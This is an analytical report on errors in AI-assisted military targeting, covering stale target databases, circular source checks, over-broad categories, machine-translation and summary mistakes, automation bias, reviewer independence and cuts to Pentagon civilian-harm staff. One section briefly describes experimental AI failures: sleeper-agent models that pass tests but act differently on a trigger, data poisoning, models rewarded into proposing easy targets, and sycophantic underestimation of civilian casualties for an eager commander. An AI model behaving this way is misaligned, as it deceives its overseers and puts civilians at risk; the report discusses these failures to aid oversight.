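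Tenet said that database upkeep was unrewarding work and often the first activity managers curtailed when resources were tight. But he thought priorities mattered more than total resources, because managers had been moving people from basic intelligence to current operations for too long. Hess (2000), in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures*, reports that Tenet had listed the databases among his top concerns in a secret document two months before the bombing. A larger staff would not have helped if managers had kept assigning everyone to the crisis of the day, but staff cuts make it harder for managers to keep people on database work.

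### The delayed replacement for MIDB

DIA began developing the replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), in 2018. It is meant to take in data automatically, use publicly available information and follow forces as they move. ExecutiveGov reported an earlier plan for full operation in 2025. In October 2024, Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* reported a new date of 2026. According to Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*, the programme's chief later said it was on track for early 2026, after which MIDB would close.

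In June 2026 MIDB and MARS were both in use, and the complete move to MARS was years behind schedule, the Los Angeles Times reported. In targeting doctrine revised that April, the Pentagon still describes MIDB as the authoritative repository and the national database for all target lists and no-strike lists. If nobody records that a barracks has become a school, the building therefore stays available as a target and also stays off the no-strike list.

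Old entries can stay outdated in a new database. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* names both MIDB and the newer MARS as sources of the outdated intelligence on Iran. GAO had also identified a risk in the design of MARS. Only certain defence organisations may update MIDB, which slows corrections, whereas DIA wanted anyone in defence intelligence to be able to add or change records in MARS. This could make records more current but also let in more mistakes, and it was unclear to GAO how DIA would check all these entries promptly.

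GAO's one recommendation was that DIA properly plan how to involve the people who would use MARS. DIA issued such a plan in June 2021, and GAO closed the recommendation. GAO had put off examining the programme's cost and schedule because pandemic restrictions kept staff from analysing the classified data. No later public GAO report on MARS seems to exist, so the audit that would explain the delay is either classified or missing.

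Analysts also record remarks on satellite images in at least two tools that have historically had no link to the targeting database, and people familiar with the tools told the Los Angeles Times that the problem continues. An analyst who uses one of them to note that a building has changed does not update the target record. This happened with a 2019 note about the school in Minab.

Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argue that human analysts, not software, were responsible for the error. This is a fair account of how a record becomes outdated, but responsibility for using the record is a separate matter. Whoever connects an old database to a fast targeting system also decides whether the system will stop at an entry that nobody has confirmed for ten years.

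To detect a stale record, a reviewer needs to know the date of the latest image and when someone last confirmed what the building was used for. The date of the last edit can mislead, since the edit may have only corrected a spelling. It also helps to search the imagery tools for remarks and to ask people who know the place. Some American officials knew where the Chinese embassy was, but none of them helped review the target.

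### One source counted several times

Data fusion makes the case for a target look stronger when several feeds agree, which is reasonable only if the feeds are independent. If a second detector checks the 474 buildings flagged by the illustrative detector, and has the same error rates but makes unrelated mistakes, it will confirm about 162 of the 180 military buildings and about 9 of the 294 others. Roughly 95% of the buildings with two flags will then be military. If the second feed merely copies the first, it will confirm all 474 and the military share will still be 38%, though the screen may show "two sources" in both cases.

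MIDB feeds hundreds of intelligence, planning and operations systems, according to GAO, so copies of a single entry can reach an analyst through several systems under different names.

The Belgrade bombing involved this error too. Reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those in a database. They matched because an analyst had entered the same mistaken location there. Tenet called this check a "circular process". Nobody at the three CIA meetings that reviewed the nomination had asked how the officer found the building. The target package contained no warning that the location was uncertain.

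The only useful challenge came from an intelligence officer who had no role in the nomination. He heard about it by chance and remembered seeing, years before, that the headquarters was a block away. Three days before the strike, he telephoned the task force in Naples. He then found information that supported his doubt but could not pass it on before leaving for a training course. When he called again on the day of the bombing, the aircraft was already on its way, and the people he spoke to thought he meant that the building was still a legitimate target. His memory was a better check than all the matching databases because it came from a different source.

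A reviewer should be suspicious when sources agree too exactly. Two independent observations of a building will rarely give coordinates that match to the last digit or misspell a name the same way. For each source in the file, the reviewer should be able to find out who or what observed the target and when. Two sources that trace back to the same observation count as one.

### Categories drawn too widely

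Software can apply a category correctly and still propose civilians as targets if the category describes things that civilians also do. Just Security points out that aid workers, for example, often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of communications equipment, and talk regularly with armed groups to avoid being attacked by mistake. A model that looks for organised, well-protected groups in contact with fighters will also pick out aid workers. Lavender's reported error rate of 10% leaves out this kind of mistake.

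One remedy is to train models to recognise protective emblems. The Geneva Conventions and their protocols designate the red cross, red crescent and red crystal for this purpose, and deliberately attacking people or objects bearing them is a war crime. Yet the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers, according to Just Security, which believes the emblems are either absent from the training data or present only as background noise. Just Security wants testers to fail any system that recommends a strike where a protected emblem is visible, and commanders to certify before deployment that a system can handle the local civilian conditions.

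Fighters could paint a red cross on an ammunition lorry. The law already forbids this, and a detected emblem would only need to send the case to a person for a closer look. The greater weakness of an emblem test is that most civilians display no emblem. The World Central Kitchen convoy that Israeli forces struck in April 2024 was visibly marked, but with the charity's own logo. Satellite images of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed no flags or seals. An emblem test would need few resources and be worth having, but it would protect only a small part of the civilian population. No public test appears to show how well any military model would recognise emblems.

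A reviewer should check whether a category is too broad by reading its definition and asking which civilians would also fit it. The reviewer should check the list of reasons in a target file the same way. If an aid worker, a taxi driver or a displaced family could have done everything on the list, those reasons are not yet enough to identify the target as a fighter.

### Invented or overconfident text

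Language models produce text that is likely to follow from the text they have processed, and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. The same is true of models that transcribe or translate speech. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) found that the Israeli military had made heavy use of transcription and translation tools, and of OpenAI models, since October 2023, though the data did not show which OpenAI models. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its model for transcribing and translating speech, can add words that nobody spoke, including violent ones. In the transcript of an intercepted call, an invented threat would look like evidence. No public case shows that such an error has led to a strike.

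An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, and that its AI tools make intelligence more accurate. But listening to the original audio is an extra step, and people tend to skip such steps when hundreds of files are waiting.

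AI for Less Suffering reproduces a passage from the same investigation in which an officer described a spreadsheet attached to several people's profiles. The spreadsheet was titled "finals" in Arabic and contained at least 1,000 students' names from an exam list in one area of Gaza. The officer said it was the only incriminating item in those people's files. It is unclear from his account which program made the mistake, but anyone who could read Arabic would have noticed it on opening the spreadsheet.

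AI-written plans can also contain plausible mistakes. In DASH-2, a 2025 Air Force experiment, AI wrote plans for striking a set of targets about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked (Freedberg, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*). One kind of mistake was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day, according to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Such subtle errors take more expertise to catch than absurd ones (Breaking Defense, 2025). A general involved in the work expected later versions to make fewer of them, and they probably will. Until then, cutting experienced weapons planners removes the people best able to recognize a bad plan.

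No public test seems to measure how often the language models in Maven invent or distort information. A reviewer can still check a summary by tracing each important statement to a source report. A name or number that appears only in the summary is a warning sign. Another is a missing qualifier such as "probably", because intelligence analysts usually state how sure they are and a summary can easily leave that out.

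### Failures seen in experiments

Some other failures have appeared in laboratories but not, as far as the public record shows, in military operations. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists several that could affect targeting. An adversary might corrupt a model's training data or deceive the model with false sensor readings during operations. Someone might also tamper with a model to create what researchers call a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally in tests but differently when it meets a particular trigger.

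A model can also go wrong without sabotage. If its trainers reward confirmed targets, it may learn to propose easy, unimportant ones. If they reward agreement with existing doctrine, it may do badly against an enemy who fights in an unfamiliar way. Language models have recommended escalation too readily in simulated nuclear crises. They also tend to give answers that please users, so a targeting system could underestimate civilian casualties for a commander who is keen to strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add human failings, including automation bias and the loss of skills that people no longer practise.

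The errors documented in real wars, such as an old address, a bad translation or a misidentified jug of water, are more ordinary than most of these failures. The unusual ones may be rare, or investigators may have had no way to detect them. Passing a test is weak evidence that a system is not a sleeper agent, because sleeper agents are designed to pass tests. Flattery is much easier to test for. An inspector could ask the system for the same casualty estimate twice, saying once that the commander wants the strike to go ahead and once that the commander has doubts, and see whether the number changes.

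## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Military officials usually answer worries about bad recommendations by pointing out that a person has to approve them. That approval only adds a name to the file unless the reviewer would probably have refused a wrong recommendation. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

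### Trusting software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, for instance by approving a strike on a building that the software has mislabelled. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, an officer may see no blue no-strike zone around a building and so never ask whether it is a clinic. Errors of omission are harder to investigate because there is no record of the questions people didn't ask.

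The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output even when there is good evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives, and it can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them, but on either account the crew would have done better to trust the system.

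More accurate software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This makes sense, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 98 files out of 100 will come to expect nothing wrong in the next one. Improvements to Maven's models could therefore reduce the number of wrong recommendations while making reviewers more likely to miss each one that remains.

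### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The standard military example of automation bias comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The system also got no valid reply when it queried the Tornado's identification transponder.

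The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, they were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. If they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

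The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. They were trained this way because a crew facing a salvo of ballistic missiles has no time to debate each one. But over Iraq, friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, which made that trust dangerous.

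Kahn and colleagues point out that if an armed force's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors stem from decisions made higher up. It would therefore be unfair to blame only the crews. Anyone investigating a wrongful approval should read the training material and standing procedures before concluding that the operator was careless.

### The Kabul strike of 2021

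People also misread targets when no targeting software is involved. Before the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021, for example, observers mistook an aid worker's water jugs for explosives. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at the city's airport, and American staff were expecting another attack. They had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, but the one they followed belonged to the aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, who was employed by an American organisation.

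They watched him for about eight hours. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, but did not blame a software recommendation. He found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

The Kabul team had eight hours and the Patriot crew had about a minute, so a lack of time can't explain both mistakes. The Kabul staff already believed the car was carrying a bomb, so watching it longer gave them more to misread. They needed someone who hadn't started with that belief, and Said recommended measures to break confirmation bias in strike teams.

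Supporters of targeting software can fairly cite this case. A program that only marked people near the car might have drawn attention to the child. Removing software from targeting would leave commanders relying on the kind of judgment that failed in Kabul.

### The experiment with West Point cadets

There is little direct evidence on how soldiers treat advice from AI. The best starting point is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment on 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia, with only urban adults sampled in the last two. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners with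 a little knowledge are overconfident.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. They invited 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

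Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback. Ten scored rounds followed, five easier and five harder, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

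After each answer, participants usually received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still undergoing testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In the control rounds, they received no advice.

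| | West Point cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

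In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI, at 8.3% (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) compared with 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that West Point's training caused the difference. The comparison group took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and chatbots became common in between. The public's practice score was also barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice, even from an adviser of unknown quality. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly.

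Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Their figures of about 45% probably overstate how often good advice was rejected. The table's shares for the cadets are based on 516 rounds, about as many as one would expect if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice. The AI should have been right in about half of those, or 258, and the cadets left their answer unchanged in 229 rounds where it was right. In many of these, they had presumably already given the right answer, so they had nothing to change.

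The same measure misses participants who had already made the AI's mistake independently, since they had no reason to switch either. A targeting reviewer can easily be in this position. If the reviewer and the software both relied on the same old record, they will reach the same conclusion, and the reviewer will feel no pressure to change their answer.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and they treated AI and human advisers much the same. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. The behaviour is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Officers who trust an adviser because they are told it was tested can therefore be misled if the claim is inaccurate.

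*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group ARI, is much more pessimistic. It argues that automation bias and short decision times make human supervision collapse under realistic conditions. A survey with a median length of 12 minutes can't refute that, because it involved no fatigue or consequences and did not test errors of omission. The survey's AI was also wrong about half the time, which gave respondents more reason to keep checking than an officer has when the software is nearly always right.

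Still, the cadets did well with only seconds to look at each aircraft, so ARI's claim is too sweeping. But in the easier rounds they could confirm the right answer by comparing the picture with a guide, and many targeting officers have no such check. An officer can't tell from a map that a building changed hands six years ago, however long they study it.

### Why a second signature may add nothing

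To catch errors, a command can assign a second person to review each recommendation. How much this helps depends on what that person looks at.

Suppose software produces 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors finds 14 and misses 6. An equally good second reviewer, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, catches about 4 of those 6, leaving about 2. But if the second reviewer reads the same faulty record as the first, all 6 remain.

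This happens because the 6 errors that got past the first reviewer are not a random selection. They may all involve buildings whose records are out of date but otherwise complete and consistent. Nothing in the file reveals the problem, so more careful reviewers of the same file will approve them too. Suppose instead that the second reviewer is mediocre but has recent photographs of the sites, and catches half of the remaining errors. That leaves 3, fewer than if any number of excellent reviewers had checked the same file.

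A formula shows the same thing:

errors left = h + (e − h) × (1 − c)ⁿ

Here e is the number of wrong recommendations, h is the number whose errors can't be seen from the shared file, c is the proportion of visible errors that each reviewer catches, and n is the number of reviewers. The formula assumes that reviewers miss visible errors independently. Adding reviewers reduces only the number of visible errors that they all miss. To reduce h, someone has to bring in information from outside the file. Before the Belgrade embassy bombing, reviewers at several headquarters approved the target without any such information.

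Two reviewers can be more or less independent of each other. Analysts from the same unit, with the same training and commander, will tend to overlook the same things even if they use different photographs. A second reviewer who can see that a respected colleague has already approved a target may also check it less carefully, so it helps if the second reviewer reaches a conclusion before seeing the first one's.

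Extra review also leads a command to reject some valid targets. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 sound recommendations, one reviewer will reject 49 of them and two will reject about 96. A commander whose troops are under missile fire may reasonably find this unacceptable, since some of the rejected targets could be the launchers. Wrongly rejecting a fixed building does much less harm, because staff can resubmit it with better evidence the next day, while a strike can't be undone.

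In July 2026, Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is the right instinct, but a non-AI source may not be independent. If a recommendation started from a stale entry in MIDB, the old non-AI database of foreign military sites, an officer could check it against the same entry and reasonably argue that this met the requirement. A better rule would require evidence that does not derive from whatever produced the recommendation.

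### What counts as certain enough

Reviewers also need to agree on what their words mean. American intelligence standards define "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%. If an analyst means 55% and a commander understands 80%, the commander will expect 20 mistakes among 100 such targets when there are about 45.

In February 2026, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), issued an advisory titled *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting* (DODIG-2026-056). It makes two recommendations, but its contents are classified and DoD OIG offers no redacted version, so the public knows little about the evidence behind the advisory.

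An unclassified evaluation of the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, completed in May, shows part of the problem (DoD OIG, 2026). Under the programme's action plan, the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was to standardise the terms that operations and intelligence doctrine use for levels of certainty. The Joint Staff copied standard terms from its intelligence doctrine into other publications. The inspector general thought this might not meet the plan's intent, because doctrine is official advice that does not bind anyone, and because the Joint Staff had not set how confident an officer must be in the intelligence before treating a target as positively identified.

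The Joint Staff objected that the plan asked only for common terms in doctrine, not for a directive or fixed levels of certainty in positive identification. It is right about the wording of the task, but common terms do little good if nobody has decided which of them describes enough certainty to attack. Currently, two commands could read the same evidence, describe it in the same words and reach opposite decisions, each following its own rules.

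The Pentagon could set a minimum level of confidence for each type of strike and require the approving officer to record how confident they were. A single minimum for every situation would be a mistake, since a pilot defending a convoy can't wait for the evidence that planners should demand before bombing a building. An investigator could then compare the officer's recorded confidence with the evidence. Without a standard, an officer can say afterwards that the target seemed certain enough, and that is hard to disprove.

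DoD OIG also recommended that the Joint Staff give commands sample material, including a policy on positive identification and training on cognitive bias. Most commands have not carried out strikes recently and have had to write much of their own guidance. The Joint Staff partly agreed, but said it already shared lessons and could not speed up its process for learning them without losing quality. DoD OIG still lists the recommendation as unresolved.

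### What a reviewer needs

Researchers outside the military have tried to set out general conditions for a person to supervise an AI system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four from earlier work by Sterz and others. The person must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which fatigue can take away), and the motivation to do the job properly. These conditions also apply to a person reviewing targeting recommendations.

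Careful review takes time. If each review takes 30 minutes, 1,000 recommendations need 500 hours of work, or about 42 people each working a 12-hour shift. At 20 seconds each, the pace one Israeli officer described for Lavender, one person could finish in under six hours, although Kahn and colleagues think that reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. The 30-minute figure is an assumption, and some targets need far less time. But a command that wants both the software's speed and a serious review of every target needs enough people to do the reviews.

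Time to review helps little unless the reviewer can open the original image, intercept or report and see its date. An explanation written by the software can't replace that evidence. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite finds that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently, while simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The original evidence may itself be wrong, so the reviewer also needs a separate source, such as a new photograph or a colleague who knows the town.

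Reviewing everything can also wear people down. Faas and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the system's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. People reviewing targeting recommendations probably get similarly bored, though their task is very different.

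Reviewing only borderline cases would be risky in targeting. A recommendation based on an outdated record would not look borderline if nothing in the software's data showed that the record was outdated. Reviewers would also have to examine a random sample of the recommendations that look safe.

Training can help people notice their own biases. The Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the most sensitive American raids and strikes, developed its own course on cognitive bias and required it in mission rehearsals and before deployments, according to the Defense Department's inspector general. The Army also restarted a school for red teams, the staff who independently challenge plans and target identifications, but has since stopped funding the instructors. The programme's action plan treats red teaming as continuous work that is sometimes also a deliberate step in the targeting cycle.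 That is sensible, because a challenger who joins only at the final meeting will find that everyone else has already decided.

People also need to learn how their past judgments turned out. The cadets received feedback after every practice round, but a targeting officer may never find out who was in a building. Defense Daily's account of how American planners estimate civilian casualties describes an apparent failure to compare estimates made before strikes with the actual numbers afterwards. Without this information, a reviewer can be wrong for years while growing more confident.

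Reviewers need the authority to reject a target, or at least to send it to someone who can, without harming their careers. If approval takes one click while refusal takes a written explanation to a superior who wants 300 targets by the evening, tired reviewers will approve doubtful targets without anyone ordering them to. A command can remove some of this pressure by requiring a written reason for approvals as well, and by letting reviewers answer "not enough evidence" without having to prove that the target is civilian.

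## Which staff were cut and what work they did

The Pentagon lost many people in 2025 and 2026, but only some of them had work related to targeting. Whether a loss weakened the checking of targets depends on what the person or office did, and on whether the Pentagon dismissed an individual or abolished a post. The work continues if the Pentagon replaces a dismissed officer, though the newcomer may know less or speak less freely. Abolishing the post ends the work unless somebody else takes it on.

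### What the civilian-harm staff did

The cuts most clearly linked to targeting were to civilian harm mitigation and response (CHMR), the American military programme to foresee, reduce, record and answer for harm to civilians. ProPublica reports that around 200 people worked on it before the cuts. They worked in small teams at regional commands and special operations headquarters, and at a central office near the Pentagon, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

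The civilian-harm staff did much of their work long before a strike. Former staff told ProPublica that once a command had orders to plan a campaign, they mapped the "civilian environment" (the infrastructure civilians use and how they move around) and checked and updated the no-strike list. Target analysts start from military sites and assess whether each is worth attacking, while the civilian-harm staff started from schools, clinics and homes. This gave them a chance of finding a school that the target database still listed as a barracks.

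After a strike, the staff assessed reports of civilian deaths and tried to add the lessons to training. At the Joint Special Operations Command, a three-person team worked with the commander, Admiral Frank Bradley. Bradley ordered "comprehensive lookbacks" on errant strikes that had harmed civilians and required changes based on the findings. This account comes from notes by Wes Bryant, the Center's chief of civilian harm assessments until the Pentagon forced him out in 2025. Bryant now fiercely criticises the administration and was dismayed when Bradley later defended a strike on survivors of a boat attack, so he has little reason to flatter Bradley.

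### How far the 2022 plan got

The programme was based on an action plan that the Pentagon adopted in August 2022, a year after the Kabul drone strike. The armed forces were to finish the plan's 133 actions, grouped under 11 objectives, by the end of fiscal year 2025 on 30 September. The DoD Inspector General (2026) evaluated the results in a report dated 13 May 2026. According to its main text, 7 objectives were mostly complete and 4 were partly complete in February 2025, but an appendix gives the counts as 6 and 5 without explaining the difference. By the end of the fiscal year, none was fully complete, although the Joint Staff maintains that the first objective, setting up a steering committee, had been finished since December 2024.

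An objective was rated "mostly complete" if more than half of its actions were complete or mostly complete. An action counted as mostly complete if more than half of the organisations responsible had finished it or seemed likely to finish it by the deadline. In principle, an objective could therefore be rated mostly complete before any organisation had finished any of the actions.

The fourth objective, on knowledge of the civilian environment in targeting, was the closest to this subject. It scored well because the Pentagon had issued policies and made the Defense Intelligence Agency responsible for analyzing the civilian environment. But the commands' own intelligence products did not yet include that knowledge, and only three of the ten combatant commands could show that they had even partly addressed the civilian environment in their operational or contingency plans. The cuts therefore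 ended some checks that were working and others that existed mainly as written policy. The United States did not have a fully working system in 2024, so it would be wrong to compare the Iran campaign with one.

### What stopped in 2025

In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army separately proposed that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth close the Center or shrink it drastically. The Army also wanted to abolish the action plan and the standing instruction that made civilian-harm work a matter of policy. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center to exist. As of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision.

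The programme's steering committee, which had met seven times since December 2022, did not meet between December 2024 and September 2025, when the DoD Inspector General finished gathering evidence. The Army halted all its civilian-harm activities, including the data platform and pay for red-team instructors. Many commands moved staff out of dedicated civilian-harm posts, and the 2026 budget proposal removed most of the money for those posts. An official at one command said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm personnel and functions by March 2025. Another official did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change.

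This makes it hard to establish who was responsible. There are proposals, budget lines and reassignments, but no announced decision to end the programme, and each office can truthfully say it was waiting for someone else to decide.

The best figures for the Center come from its annual report, which a source shared with The Intercept before the Pentagon released it. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, the Center had 40 civilians, troops and contractors in January 2025 and nine people (seven civilians and two members of the military) by the end of the year. Two defence officials confirmed in mid-2026 that the number had not changed. ProPublica puts the earlier number at roughly 30, perhaps because it leaves out contractors. By either count, the Center lost at least 70% of its staff.

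Admiral Cooper said Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. ProPublica reported early in the war that the command had refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the campaign. Both may be correct, but for different dates. Anyone examining a particular strike would need the team's roster for that day to know how many advisers were available.

Each of these two losses made the other worse. The Center was partly meant to spare the commands from maintaining all the expertise themselves, and part of the command teams' job was to apply its advice. After the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, the monitoring group Airwars tried to give Southern Command its evidence of civilian casualties and learned that the command had no way to handle such reports. The Pentagon told Airwars to send them to the Center, which by then had nine people to serve the whole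 military.

Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of the programme had been cut and that most commands had no more than one adviser left. They were estimating, and many of them had lost their jobs, but their estimates seem roughly right given the figures for the Center and Central Command.

### Red-team instruction

The 2022 plan called for red teams to prevent staff from misidentifying targets. The Army's revived red-team school held its first course from August to October 2023. Its later closure looks less deliberate than the other cuts. The Joint Staff told the DoD Inspector General that Army Training and Doctrine Command had dropped the courses because they did not meet a funding threshold. The Joint Staff and the Center have begun exploring other ways to train commands with a red-teaming centre at the University at Albany.

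Officers who took the course still have what they learned, so the loss will grow slowly as they change jobs and no newly trained officers replace them. To find out whether the loss affected a strike, an inspector would have to ask whether anyone on the staff that approved the target was assigned to argue against it.

### The abandoned data platform

The data platform was meant to give every command one place to record reports of civilian harm, along with assessments, investigations and condolence payments. Commands had kept such records in different ways, if they kept them at all. With a common record, an analyst in one command could have learned that another had already made the same mistake. Planners could also have compared the casualties they expected with those that investigators later found.

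The Army had finished three of the five test releases, and the platform was due to enter use on 1 October 2025. The body of the DoD Inspector General's report describes it as on track for that date in February 2025, but according to an appendix, user tests had found it unusable, with significant problems in its interfaces and data handling. The Army gave up the platform close to its deadline. That decision is more defensible because the platform did not work, but nothing replaced it, and it was supposed to support three of the nine purposes that the law sets for the Center.

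In May 2026 Cooper said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran, according to The Intercept. A working database would have shown which reports had arrived, who was looking into them and which ones nobody had opened, though it would not have corroborated them by itself.

### Problems that predate the cuts

The programme had serious faults before anyone proposed to cut it. At least 14 Pentagon organisations told the DoD Inspector General that they struggled to hire and train qualified people. Civilian hiring was slow, and the armed forces had no established description of the skills the work required. The steering committee did not settle which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, in the plan's last year, and even then some entries listed only "combatant commands". Most commands had created cells to assess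 civilian harm, but only a few had practised using them.

The committee also could not reliably tell how much had been done. Organisations reported their own progress, and an official in the policy office said the data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff objects that it required supporting documents and sign-off by a one-star officer. The inspectors could not resolve the disagreement because the policy office refused them access to the tracking tool. It also refused to let them watch a committee meeting. In 2024 GAO had already found that some officials did not know what the plan was ultimately supposed to achieve.

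These are good reasons to reform a programme, but it is hard to find evidence that they led to the cuts. The inspector general's report describes the February 2025 proposals but not the reasons for them. The closest thing to an official explanation in the report is a December 2025 letter from Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, who wrote that the Center and related policy should "reflect the current leadership's priorities and direction". That is a claim of authority to change the programme, which Colby's superiors largely have, but it does not explain why the work is unnecessary.

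Critics outside the programme argue, in ProPublica's summary, that the law of war and normal targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could discourage commanders from adapting quickly. This argument has some force for fleeting targets, but mapping the schools around a naval base months before a war would not slow commanders during the fighting. General Dan Caine, who now chairs the Joint Chiefs, took a more favourable view while the Senate was considering his nomination, writing that commanders saw benefits in the programme.

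The Joint Staff and Colby also say that the Pentagon still meets its legal duties. Colby points out that the Center still has full-time staff and that a senior civilian official is in charge of the policy. The DoD Inspector General replied that the law requires more than appointing an official and keeping the office open.

The evaluation lists warnings that cutting civilian-harm funding and staff increases the risk of civilian casualties, failed strikes and wasted munitions. In its comments on the draft, the Joint Staff asked the inspectors to attribute these warnings to it rather than to the commands, because most of the passage came from its own "reclama" (a request to reconsider a decision). The Joint Staff therefore holds both that the law is satisfied and that the cuts make harm more likely. Both could be true, since an organisation can meet a legal minimum and still have too few people.

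More staff would not necessarily have had more influence. A defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed Center. According to another account from inside the department, the Center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes in Yemen in 2025. The Center has built an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. To judge whether the programme has recovered, one would need to know which planning meetings its staff attend and whether they have led a commander to change a target, as well as how many people it employs.

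### How much time is left for each target

A simple sum shows why the number of reviewers matters. Suppose that staff must check 1,000 targets in one day, roughly the first day's total in Iran. Ten people on 12-hour shifts have 7,200 minutes between them, or 7.2 minutes for each target. One person has 720 minutes, or about 43 seconds for each. In general:

minutes per target = (people × days × 720) ÷ targets

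The result is very different if the staff can prepare the list in advance.

| Reviewers | 1,000 targets in one day | 1,000 targets over six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 7.2 minutes each | about 5 hours each |
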